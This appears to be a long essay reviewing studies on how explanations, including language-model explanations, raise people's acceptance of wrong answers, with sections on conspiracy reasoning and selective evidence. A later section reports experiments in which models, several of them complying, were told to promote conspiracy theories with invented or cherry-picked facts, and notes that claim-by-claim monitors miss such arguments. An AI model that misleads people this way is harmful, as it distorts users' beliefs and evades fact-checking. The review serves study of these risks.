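Writing out an explanation also exposes missing steps but not false ones. A reader who tries to reproduce a model's account of how a solvent affects the body may find that they can't, and may become more cautious. A story about motives is easier to retell. The resident could write down that the manager knew, that he resigned because he knew, and that the council then hid the results, without finding a gap. This is more like retelling the plot of a film, and people judge fairly accurately how well they know a plot. The resident would correctly judge that they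 know the story, even if it is false.

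## Do language-model explanations make people accept wrong answers?

The resident cannot easily find out whether the water contains solvent. Researchers who study language models' explanations usually avoid this problem by asking questions whose answers they already know. They can then count how often people accept a wrong answer, which they call overreliance, and test whether explanations increase it.

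Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 people and an imaginary AI system called Theta. Each participant saw Theta's answers to eight factual questions before answering them. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but nobody told the participants this. Half included an explanation and half included links to sources, with some including both and some neither, so each person saw every combination once. ChatGPT wrote an explanation for the right answer and another for the wrong answer to each question.

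| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When no sources were given, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by nearly 5. It also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. After a wrong answer alone, 65% of participants had a follow-up question for Theta, compared with 28% when the wrong answer came with an explanation.

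Agreement with wrong answers was high from the start because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. The wrong answers were therefore unusually plausible, and agreement with them had little room to rise.

More overreliance doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes overall. When there were no sources, people got 47.7% of the questions right with an explanation and 44.5% without one, because they gained more on Theta's right answers than they lost on its wrong ones. A more accurate system would make the gain larger. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had agreed with it at the same rates, they would have got 72% right with an explanation and 63% without. But when the system is wrong, an explanation makes people more likely to get the question wrong too, and they often can't tell when it's wrong.

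### When an explanation contradicts itself

An explanation gives an answer apparent facts, length and fluent prose as well as coherence, so we can't tell from the table which of these persuaded people. Another of Kim and colleagues' comparisons comes closer to testing coherence. Three of ChatGPT's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People agreed with a wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent, 69.7% when it was contradictory, and about 73% when there was no explanation.

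This is roughly what the thesis predicts. If explanations persuaded people only through apparent facts or trust in the explainer, a contradictory explanation should still have been more persuasive than an answer with no explanation. It seems to have been no more persuasive, and perhaps slightly less.

However, the experimenters did not assign the contradictions, so the comparison is between three questions and nine different ones. People might have doubted Theta's answers to those three anyway. A model may also be more likely to contradict itself when the facts against an answer are well known.

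A more serious problem is that each contradiction revealed the right answer. The explanation about Brazil claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Another claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third called the platypus the only mammal that does not give birth to live young, then mentioned echidnas, which don't either. Readers who rejected these answers may have been responding to the facts more than to the incoherence. One participant calculated from the two populations that Brazil's share was closer to half.

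A better test would put the contradiction in an irrelevant detail, such as two different dates for the same census. If that also lowered agreement, the facts about population could not be the reason.

Readers have some reason to treat a contradiction as a warning. All 12 explanations for right answers were consistent, compared with 9 of the 12 for wrong answers. Based on these very small numbers, consistency has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, enough to raise confidence that an answer is right from 50% to 57%. A contradiction would be much stronger evidence that the answer was wrong. Yet people accepted about 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, even though Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to spot the problem.

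### Do sources protect readers?

Links to sources lowered agreement with Theta's wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation and by about 6 when there was one. The links led to real pages, most of which contained accurate information, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still got the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links and ignored them. Careful people may be more likely to click, which could explain some of the difference.

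Links can also raise trust without supporting the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot. The researchers attached no links, one link or five links to each answer, and for some participants they took the links at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers more when they had links, even random ones, though relevant links raised trust more. They checked the links on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any.

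People in that experiment who checked the links tended to trust the answer less. Looking at a source may have made them more sceptical, or they may have looked because they were already suspicious.

People are much more likely to read the evidence when it is easier to open. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. They saw a model's verdict on each claim and could click to open the two documents it was based on in the same window. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim.

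When the documents were easy to reach, explanations had no clear effect on overreliance. People used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when the model explained its verdict and 35.5% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. But the explanations replaced some of the reading. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who saw the model's reasons. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation, alone or with a single document, often seemed to be enough.

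### Arguments for and against an answer

Readers who see only the case for an answer may neglect the alternatives, as Koehler suggested people do when they explain something themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether also showing readers the case against the answer helps. They gave high school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. A model had answered half of the problems correctly, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

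Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw one type of explanation: arguments for each answer, arguments for and against it, the step-by-step reasoning the model wrote before answering, or a summary of that reasoning.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
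| Arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |

(Another table in the paper implies figures that differ from some of these by a point or so.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments, for and against an answer, help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this. One-sided arguments made people accept more wrong answers, but they raised acceptance of right answers by much more, so people's judgements became more accurate. The model's reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided arguments did. People who saw the summary accepted more right answers and fewer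 wrong ones than people who saw only the answer.

The experiment is also too small to rank the explanations. With 25 people judging four wrong answers each, the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% amounts to about four judgements. By a rough calculation, chance alone could also produce the differences between the figures in the last column.

People accepted 57.3% of answers both when they saw the answer alone and when they also saw arguments for and against it, but with the arguments, more of the answers they accepted were correct. The arguments therefore didn't simply make people warier. This fits the earlier finding that considering a second outcome makes people reconsider the first. It also fits a simpler explanation, that some of the arguments against wrong answers pointed out real mistakes.

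Two-sided arguments may be less useful to people who already know the answer. Participants who said they knew how to solve a problem judged the model's answer correctly 80% of the time when they saw only the answer and 62% of the time when they saw arguments on both sides. This comparison rests on few judgements, but a model can write a plausible objection to a correct answer too.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. One-sided arguments were rated helpful most often (83% of ratings), although a different model had written them after the answer was produced. The reasoning that preceded the answer was rated helpful least often (57%). People accepted 87% of the answers when they found that reasoning helpful and 36% when they didn't. Their judgements were more accurate when they found it unhelpful, so feeling that they understood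 was again a poor guide.

### Agreement, confidence and credence

The participants in these experiments judged whether answers were right, which reveals little about how confident they were. Someone who thinks an answer is 51% likely to be right will accept it, and so will someone who is certain.

Suppose people's credences in a wrong answer are spread evenly between 40% and 60%, and that everyone accepts an answer they think is more likely right than wrong. Half of them will accept the wrong answer. An explanation that raises everyone's credence by 5 points will increase the share who accept the answer to 75%. If the credences had been spread between 70% and 90%, the same explanation would not have changed anyone's decision. So the gap between 83.3% and 69.7% in the Theta experiment could come from a small change in credence or a large one.

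Confidence differs from credence in the model's answer, because researchers usually ask people how sure they are of their own final answer, whether or not it matches the model's. Someone who goes from fairly sure the model is right to fairly sure it is wrong has changed their credence a great deal, but their confidence has stayed the same.

An explanation can change how confident people are without changing their answers. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people puzzles that involved choosing the missing piece of a pattern. People answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then saw an explanation, either in words or as a picture with the influential areas highlighted. They could revise their answer each time.

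| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing an explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't make them more accurate. Everyone saw an explanation at the last stage, so some of the extra confidence could have come from having another chance to think.

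#### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured something much closer to credence by asking participants to estimate the probability that a model's answer to an exam or trivia question was right. In one set of experiments, 179 people saw answers with a long explanation, a short one or none. Every answer also included a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", and the researchers balanced these phrases across the three lengths. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

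Steyvers and colleagues found that people thought answers with short explanations were more likely to be right than answers with none, and answers with long explanations more likely still. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 57% of the time with no explanation and 54% of the time with a long one, compared with 50% for guessing. The analysis favoured there being no real difference between the two results.

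The researchers had requested both the long and short versions of each explanation, so length was almost no evidence of correctness (a likelihood ratio of about 1). People still treated greater length as evidence that the answer was right. Their confidence therefore rose more than the evidence warranted, as the thesis says, but the result doesn't show why. A longer explanation contains more apparent facts and more links between them, but it may also make the model seem more knowledgeable, and either could raise confidence.

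The models were older ones, and their explanations left out information about confidence that the models could have provided. The models' internal probabilities for their answers distinguished right from wrong about 75–78% of the time, compared with 59–60% for people reading the models' ordinary explanations. When Steyvers and colleagues selected responses in which "I am sure" or "I am not sure" matched the model's internal probability, people estimated more accurately whether the answers were right.

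#### More detailed answers

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 participants for their estimates both before and after they read an AI's response. Participants used a slider from 0% to 100% to show how likely they thought a factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion. The response had either low detail, with one citation and one key fact, or high detail, with at least two citations, two key facts and two statistics.

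Highly detailed responses moved people about 3.7 points further toward the AI's position. Responses in a neutral tone moved people by 15.6 points on average, compared with 13.2 for emphatic ones and 10.6 for hesitant ones. In about 10% of cases, people misread which side the AI had taken, so their slider ratings didn't always reflect a response to what the text claimed.

This experiment can't show whether people accept wrong answers, because the AI's factual answers were always right. The extra change in belief may also have been reasonable, since a response with two relevant citations usually deserves more belief than a response with one. Wu and colleagues increased detail by adding facts, statistics and citations, so their result fits the apparent-facts account at least as well as it fits the thesis.

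### Explaining facts that people already have

An experiment can largely separate the effect of fit from the effect of new facts by showing people the facts before the explanation. Marusich and Dhooghe's experiment on narrative explanations came close to this. The 320 participants saw a table of facts about a real person, such as a student's study time, absences and previous failures. They then saw a model's prediction of whether the student had passed a course, or whether an adult had earned more than a certain income. Some also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of the prediction.

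The explanation could add little about the student beyond what was in the table. It could mainly connect those facts to the prediction, for example by presenting regular study as a sign that the student would pass. Yet people followed the prediction more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. Their accuracy did not change meaningfully. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because explanations increased how often people followed wrong predictions at least as much as how often they followed right ones.

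People also found out after each decision whether they had been correct. After six practice rounds, they had 20 chances to learn that the model was often wrong, but explanations still increased their reliance on it.

More persuasive wording did not increase reliance further. Reliance seemed to fall back with the extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated and manipulative language. The three kinds of explanation were similar in length, so length can't explain the differences between them. But it could help explain why reliance was higher with a neutral explanation than with none, as could showing the text word by word and making people wait until it finished to respond. An explanation can also contain apparent facts about students in general, such as how strongly absences affect grades. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of fit, though it supports that effect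 better than a comparison in which the explanation introduces most of the facts would.

### Explanations that people can check

Explanations sometimes help people reject wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Participants had help from an AI system that was right on six of the ten. One group of 20 saw only the system's answers, and another also saw explanations by ChatGPT-5.

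| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Correct answers overall | 48.5% | 72.5% |

With explanations, people did better than the system did alone. The groups were small, but the difference in overall accuracy was far too large to attribute to chance. Explanations by human experts helped much less, raising accuracy only to 55.5%. Participants also found the experts' explanations less clear, so ChatGPT-5's fluency may have helped here by making its reasoning easier to follow.

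A likely reason for the improvement is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A reader can check each step of the explanation against the question, and a wrong answer will usually require a step that doesn't follow. The resident can't test a claim about the manager's motive this way.

Complete information helps people only if they can use it. The exam problems in Palod and colleagues' experiment were also complete, but most participants lacked the knowledge to check each step. Cohen and colleagues gave 100 other people pattern puzzles that were fully visible, but those who read explanations in words had to match sentences about shapes to a picture. They found the right answer to only 16% of the puzzles that the AI got wrong. This was the lowest rate of the four groups that had help from an AI, though the differences between the groups could have been due to chance.

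## Can true facts be joined into a false belief?

The resident can confirm that headache visits rose, that the water plant's manager resigned and that the council postponed its report. If the water is clean, a story built on these facts still leads to a false belief, and checking each fact separately will not reveal the mistake. Many conspiracy theories are built in a similar way. People had studied them for decades before language models could write explanations.

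### The appeal of stray facts

Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of an event in which a small group, acting in secret, plays an important part. Some are true, as the Watergate scandal showed. Keeley asked what is wrong with the others, and concluded that no definition can separate them from the true ones in advance.

He argues that conspiracy theorists rely chiefly on errant data, meaning facts that the official account leaves unexplained or that seem to contradict it. In 1995 a truck bomb killed 168 people at a federal building in Oklahoma City, and a jury later convicted Timothy McVeigh, a former soldier. But early news reports suggested that a federal law-enforcement agency had received a warning, and nobody ever explained those reports. McVeigh had also driven away in a car without licence plates, which seems too foolish for the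 man who planned the attack. According to one popular theory, the agency knew of the plot, failed to stop it and then framed McVeigh, who had only a minor role.

This theory explains everything the official account does and the stray facts as well. Keeley considers this the main source of such theories' apparent strength, because people normally prefer a theory that explains more. Thagard's ECHO program would also rate it higher for explaining more. But Keeley points out that even the best possible theory should leave some data unexplained, because some data are false. If ten of 200 reports about an event are mistaken, a completely true account will conflict with or fail to explain those ten, and any theory that treats all 200 as accurate must be wrong.

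Stray facts can still be worth pursuing. The oddity in Mercury's orbit was, and general relativity explained it without special assumptions. The Oklahoma City theory, however, has to assume a warning, a bungled operation, a frame-up and a great many people who kept quiet.

People with something to hide do mislead investigators, so believers in a conspiracy theory can sometimes be right to treat evidence against it as part of the cover-up. Keeley therefore thinks critics are too quick when they complain, as they often do, that nothing could refute such a theory. Anyone who had dropped the Watergate theory at the first contrary evidence would have missed a real conspiracy. Keeley objects instead that when other agencies and the press later investigate and find nothing, the believer has to add them to the plot, and the theory becomes less believable as it grows. Suppose each person who knows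 a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that everyone keeps it for the year is 90% with ten people, but only 0.7% with 500.

In probability theory, an outcome and its absence cannot both make a claim more likely. The resident treated the postponed report as slight evidence of solvent in the water, so an on-time report showing clean water would have been evidence against it. That evidence might be weak if the council could have faked the report. Suppose the council would publish a clean report 95% of the time if the water is safe and 70% of the time if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.74, which lowers a credence of 8.7% to 6.6%. Distrust of the council cannot justify treating both a missing report and a clean one as evidence of a cover-up.

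### Seeing patterns in noise

A person who readily sees patterns in random events might also be quick to connect a resignation with a postponed report. Van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017), in *Connecting the dots*, tested part of this idea by showing 264 Americans the results of 100 random coin tosses, in ten strings of ten. People rated each string from "completely random" to "completely determined". Those who saw more order in the tosses also agreed more with well-known conspiracy theories (a correlation of 0.37) and with a theory about the energy drink Red Bull that the researchers adapted for the study (0.44).

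Random sequences contain more clusters than people expect. One of the strings had five tails in a row, and the first string people saw happened to be symmetrical, with six heads in the middle. People can understandably mistake such strings for the work of some process.

The correlation has other possible explanations. Someone who tends to pick high numbers on any scale would score highly on both measures. Believing in conspiracies might also lead people to see patterns, since in another experiment by van Prooijen and colleagues, changing people's belief in one conspiracy theory affected how much they saw patterns in world events. Van Prooijen and colleagues also mention an earlier study by other researchers that found no relationship between conspiracy beliefs and how random people thought sequences were.

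A later experiment distinguished seeing objects that are not there from a tendency to answer yes. Müller and Hartmann (2023), in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, showed 723 people a series of noisy images, some containing a face or a house. Believers in the paranormal more often reported an object in pure noise and were worse at telling real objects from noise. The results for conspiracy beliefs were less clear, because the number of false sightings depended on how common real objects were in the series. Both relationships were small compared with other differences in performance. Earlier that year, Hartmann and Müller (2023), in *Illusory perception of visual patterns in pure noise*, had found that people who saw more objects in noise also agreed more with conspiracy theories about COVID-19.

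A general tendency to see patterns may therefore explain some of the differences between people, but probably not many. These experiments also did not measure whether people with this tendency are more easily persuaded when another person or a language model supplies the connection.

### A belief system that supports itself

People who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others. In 1994 the sociologist Ted Goertzel proposed that such beliefs can form a "monological belief system", in which each belief supports the rest. Wood, Douglas and Sutton explain in *Dead and Alive* that one successful plot makes others seem possible, and in time a conspiracy can become a person's default explanation for any event.

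Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Belief Systems*, argues that it is normal and reasonable to use one belief as evidence for another. Someone who learns that officials lied about one matter should find it more likely that they lied about a second. The reasoning goes wrong if the person then treats the second lie as further proof of the first, because this counts the same evidence twice, as jurors sometimes do. Hagen argues that the studies usually cited do not show that conspiracy theorists make this mistake.

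Wood and colleagues looked for such a system by asking people about theories that contradict each other. In their first study, 137 students rated their agreement with several claims about Princess Diana on a seven-point scale. Students who agreed more strongly that she had faked her own death also tended to agree more strongly that business rivals of her companion's family had killed her (a correlation of 0.25). In the second study, 102 students rated two theories about Osama bin Laden: that he was already dead when American forces raided his compound, and that he was still alive. These ratings also correlated positively, at 0.21.

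The second correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for how strongly each student suspected a cover-up. Wood and colleagues explained this with Thagard's theory. Both stories about bin Laden cohere with the belief that the authorities deceive the public, and this shared support could outweigh the contradiction between them.

Critics objected that the students might not have believed either theory. Agreement with the claim that Diana faked her death averaged 1.52 out of 7, so even a rating of 2 was relatively high. In an example Hagen borrows from the philosopher Lee Basham, a person who has lost some keys may think it quite likely that they are in the front door and equally likely that they are in the kitchen, without believing that they are in both places.

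People with consistent beliefs could produce the correlation. Suppose one student is 90% sure that bin Laden died in the raid and gives each of the other two theories 5%. A second student, who trusts the government less, is only 50% sure and gives each of the other two 25%. The second student rates both of those theories as more likely than the first does, yet each student's probabilities add up to 100%.

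Shared disbelief strongly affected the correlation between beliefs in contradictory theories. Van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, asked 7,641 people in four studies about pairs of such theories and whether they accepted the official account of each event. Among people who accepted it, the average correlation between beliefs in the two theories was 0.43, because people who firmly rejected one usually rejected the other too. Among people who did not accept it, the correlation was −0.13, and −0.25 for theories that disagreed about whether someone was dead or alive.

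In one exception, a large Dutch sample, people who rejected the official account of climate change were more likely to say that it isn't happening if they also said that humans don't cause it. Even so, most people who reject an official account seem to treat the alternatives as rivals, as they should. This undermines the claim that people ignore contradictions between theories that fit their general distrust. Distrust may still make each theory seem more plausible, which would help explain why the same generated explanation might persuade one resident and not another.

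### Three suspicious facts out of 200

The resident's credence of 8.7% rested on the unstated assumption that nobody had chosen the three facts because they looked suspicious. If someone did choose them for that reason, the calculation changes completely.

Suppose that 200 unrelated things happened in the town that spring, and that each had a 5% chance of looking suspicious even if the water was clean. On average, ten of them would. The chance that fewer than three would is:

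0.95²⁰⁰ + 200 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹⁹ + 19,900 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁹⁸ ≈ 0.002

So someone who searches the town's news for three suspicious facts will find them about 99.8% of the time when there is no solvent. Even if the search always succeeded when there was a solvent, the likelihood ratio of finding three would be only 1.002, which would raise the resident's credence from 5% to 5.01%.

Now suppose contaminated water would make each of the 200 things 1.5 times as likely to look suspicious, raising the chance from 5% to 7.5%. The table shows what the resident should conclude in different situations, again starting from a 5% chance that the water is contaminated.

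| What the resident learns | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| Three things named in advance all look suspicious | 3.4 | 15% |
| Someone searched all 200 and found three that do | 1.002 | 5.01% |
| Exactly 10 of the 200 look suspicious | 0.36 | 1.9% |
| Exactly 15 of the 200 look suspicious | 3.2 | 14% |

The first two rows could involve the same three facts, all of them true. In the third row, the ten suspicious facts would make a long and alarming explanation, but clean water would produce ten on average, and contaminated water about 15. A resident who knew the full count should therefore worry less than before.

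Choosing which facts to include also makes it easier to tell a coherent story. Ten suspicious facts can form 120 different sets of three, and a writer can pick the set that fits together best. Those facts then fit together largely because the writer chose them for that reason.

A selected fact can still be useful evidence if the same search would rarely have succeeded had the claim been false. If each of the 200 things had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning out a certain way in a town with clean water, a search would find one that did about 2% of the time. Such a find could have a likelihood ratio of up to 50. A laboratory test that detected solvent in the tap water might be evidence of this kind, even if the person who mentioned it had been looking for something alarming.

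A reader of a generated explanation usually can't tell how many facts it was selected from. A language model asked why the water might be making people ill will select facts that fit the question, and it has far more than 200 to choose from. The reader sees only three facts and the links between them.

### When a model argues for a conspiracy

Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. An advocate can do it by choosing which facts to mention, leaving out their context, or placing two facts side by side so that one seems to have caused the other. Language models can do it too, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

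Their four studies involved 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their confidence again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

The first three studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model was allowed to invent evidence in the first two, but in the third it was told to persuade people using only accurate claims.

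| Version of GPT-4o | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims among its arguments for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without its usual safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

When the model was free to lie, it moved people about as far on average towards a conspiracy theory as away from one. But in the first study, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. So the arguments for a theory more often persuaded people that it had some merit, while those against it more often persuaded people to give it up.

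People also rated the model more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy. In the first study, they thought its arguments were stronger and said they had learned more new information. They judged it no more biased than the model that argued against the conspiracy.

Telling the model to be accurate reduced its effect by about two thirds. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to support the theory, the model did not try to, and it often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which accounts for part of the reduction. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard version's effect, which would be 7 to 8 points.

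Accuracy therefore gave some protection, because fewer true facts supported a false theory than opposed it, or because the supporting facts were less convincing, but it did not prevent the model from misleading people. In each of Costello and colleagues' three studies, belief still rose in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims in favour of the theory were most accurate, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points.

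These figures do not isolate the effect of true facts. The accurate version still made about one false claim in every 17, and another language model did the fact-checking. After seeing the data, the researchers also chose to compare the most accurate conversations, which may have been about more plausible theories. About 2% of the theories were rated true, and a rise in belief in those would have been an improvement.

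A true fact that fits a theory can be evidence for it, but it is weaker evidence when a model was told to find supporting facts, as in the other cases. A model's conversations typically contained around 12 checkable claims. Twelve independent facts with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 each would have a combined ratio of 3.1, which would justify a rise in confidence from 55%, roughly the average starting point, to 79%. People's confidence rose by only 4.6 points, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.2. Even that rise may not have been justified, because the model could almost always have found a dozen supporting facts, so their combined ratio was probably much closer to 1.

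Costello and colleagues describe the problem as a gap between local truth (whether each claim in an argument is true) and global truth (whether the conclusion is true). They suggest that local truth may be only a weak guide to global truth. Fact-checkers usually check one claim at a time, so they may find nothing to correct in a misleading argument. Software that monitors a model for false statements could miss such an argument for the same reason.

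The studies leave open whether the facts persuaded people because they fitted together or because there were so many of them. Every conversation supplied both facts and links between them. The researchers attribute the effect mainly to the number of apparent facts.

#### Newer models

The fourth study replaced GPT-4o with four of the most advanced models at the time. Each had its developer's normal safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence.

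| Model | Tried to argue for the theory | False claims when told to argue for it | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

Three of the models raised belief more than GPT-4o had. GPT-5.2 lowered it, because it usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory. So a capable model can resist being used this way, but most of the developers' safeguards did not make their models do so.

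Among the three models that cooperated, the one with the lowest rate of false claims raised belief at least as much as the others, so a higher rate evidently wasn't necessary for greater persuasion. But 40.7% of its claims were false, which is still a large share, and the models differ in many other ways, including how well they write.

People in the fourth study also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory cut the share of people who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory increased that share by at most 9 points, even with the models that raised belief by 20 points or more. People may privately entertain a theory that they would not risk their reputation on.

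#### Corrections

The researchers then told everyone who had talked to a model arguing for a conspiracy that it might have used false information. These participants had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the model's false claims. This correction lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first study and 15.4 in the second, leaving it 5.8 and 3.2 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant was initially 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The first conversation raised this to 99%, and the correction lowered it to 10%.

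Students in the firefighter experiments kept much of their belief after learning that the evidence was fictitious. The results may differ because the students heard only that the cases were invented, whereas the second conversation here also explained why specific claims were wrong. The students had also written their explanations themselves.

It can make sense to end up more sceptical than at the start. An advocate with good evidence would presumably have used it, so learning that a model had to invent its case is some evidence that no good case exists. The correction may also have been another persuasive conversation, since earlier research had found that dialogues with a model can reduce conspiracy beliefs.

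Paltering is harder to correct. The correction worked by rebutting false claims, but the statement that the manager resigned in May can't be rebutted because it is true. A useful correction would have to supply what the story left out, such as how often managers resign, how many other facts the writer omitted, or what else could explain the facts that were included. People gave their final ratings immediately, so the results don't show whether the effects of the corrections lasted.

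### Models can mislead themselves

A model may also accept the links in an explanation it writes. Hu and colleagues, whose police officer example appeared at the start, tested whether models accept claims that true fragments suggest but do not establish. They gave 14 models simulated social media feeds about six real events. Each feed contained only truthful material, selected and arranged to suggest one of 1,090 rumours. The models then judged whether the feed supported the rumour.

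Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time, often after expressing high confidence in their reading of the feed. In a feed about the siege of a Sydney café, for example, the number 13 appeared near reports about hostages, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages, although the posts didn't say whether the 13 people were hostages.

Hu and colleagues call this narrative overfitting. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than known to be false, so a rumour that a model accepted may have been true, but the posts were not enough evidence for it. The tests used older or relatively small models, and more capable ones might do better. Two of the small models accepted more rumours when asked to reason step by step, perhaps because the extra reasoning filled in the story.

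Further review helped little. When five runs of a model decided by majority vote, the average acceptance rate ranged from 60% to 75% across groups of models. When another model read the original feed and all five reports before deciding, the range was 58% to 70%. Olsson's point about copied testimony would predict this, since the five runs saw the same posts and tended to supply the same missing link.

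How much a fact changes a model's belief, or a person's, does not show whether the fact supports that belief, so software can't detect misleading evidence by measuring the size of its effect. For six models, Hu and colleagues identified the post in each feed that most increased belief in the rumour when the model read it alone. Deleting that post reversed 15.5% of the verdicts, compared with 4.8% when they deleted another post at random. They also built feeds about invented worlds in which they knew every fact, and found that the models responded in similar ways to posts that really did establish the claim.

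### Withdrawing the links

Hu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that examines support directly. It first labels each post by whether it would establish the claim if accurate, merely makes the claim plausible given an assumption, counts against it, or is irrelevant. It then removes the assumptions and checks whether any post that would establish the claim remains. If none does and the feed strongly promotes the claim, the monitor raises an alarm.

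Their example is the claim that an airport has closed. Posts about delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers all make a closure seem likely, but flights can be delayed at an open airport. A post quoting an official closure notice would establish the claim on its own.

The monitor raised an alarm for 91% of the misleading feeds and for only 4% of feeds that presented ordinary reports of the same events in order. The researchers then gave its warnings to four models and let them answer "uncertain". The accuracy of the models' decisions rose by 11 to 29 percentage points on the original feeds and by 6 to 14 points on versions with fictional names.

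Much of this gain could have come from general caution. The test contained 158 rumours and 80 true claims, so a model that accepted nothing would have been right 66% of the time. With the warnings, the four models scored between 68% and 77% on the versions with fictional names, and lower on the originals. The warnings also came with a new "uncertain" option, and answering "uncertain" about a rumour counted as correct.

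The monitor responds to more than a feed's tone. The feeds for true claims used the same selection and arrangement as the feeds for rumours and promoted their claims just as strongly, but the monitor found a post that directly established the claim in 39% of the feeds for true claims and only 6% of the feeds for rumours. It found no such post for the other 61% of true claims, so a model that relied on the monitor would have had reason to doubt them.

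These misses may occur partly because the monitor checks for support in one post at a time, so it cannot detect when facts establish a claim only in combination. Hu and colleagues give the example of a plane's rapid descent, which takes two altitude readings at known times to show. The dates that linked the wool coat to the woman's rashes would fail the check for the same reason. Hu and colleagues suggest that a better monitor would trace each step from the facts to the conclusion and look for the one that lacks support.

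The resident can apply a version of the check by hand. Crossing out "he resigned because he knew" and "the council was hiding the results" leaves only the three facts. None of them establishes that there is solvent in the water, so a strict monitor would raise an alarm. Unlike the monitor, the resident can also consider how much weak support the three facts give together. The probability of solvent is the original 8.7% if the resident came across the facts by chance, and barely above 5% if the model searched for them.

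## What persuades more: the fit between claims or the number of apparent facts?

Crossing out the links in an explanation protects readers only if the links are what persuades them. Apparent facts may instead persuade people regardless of how a text arranges them. The best evidence for this view comes from very large experiments in which people discussed politics with language models.

### Prompts for facts and prompts for stories

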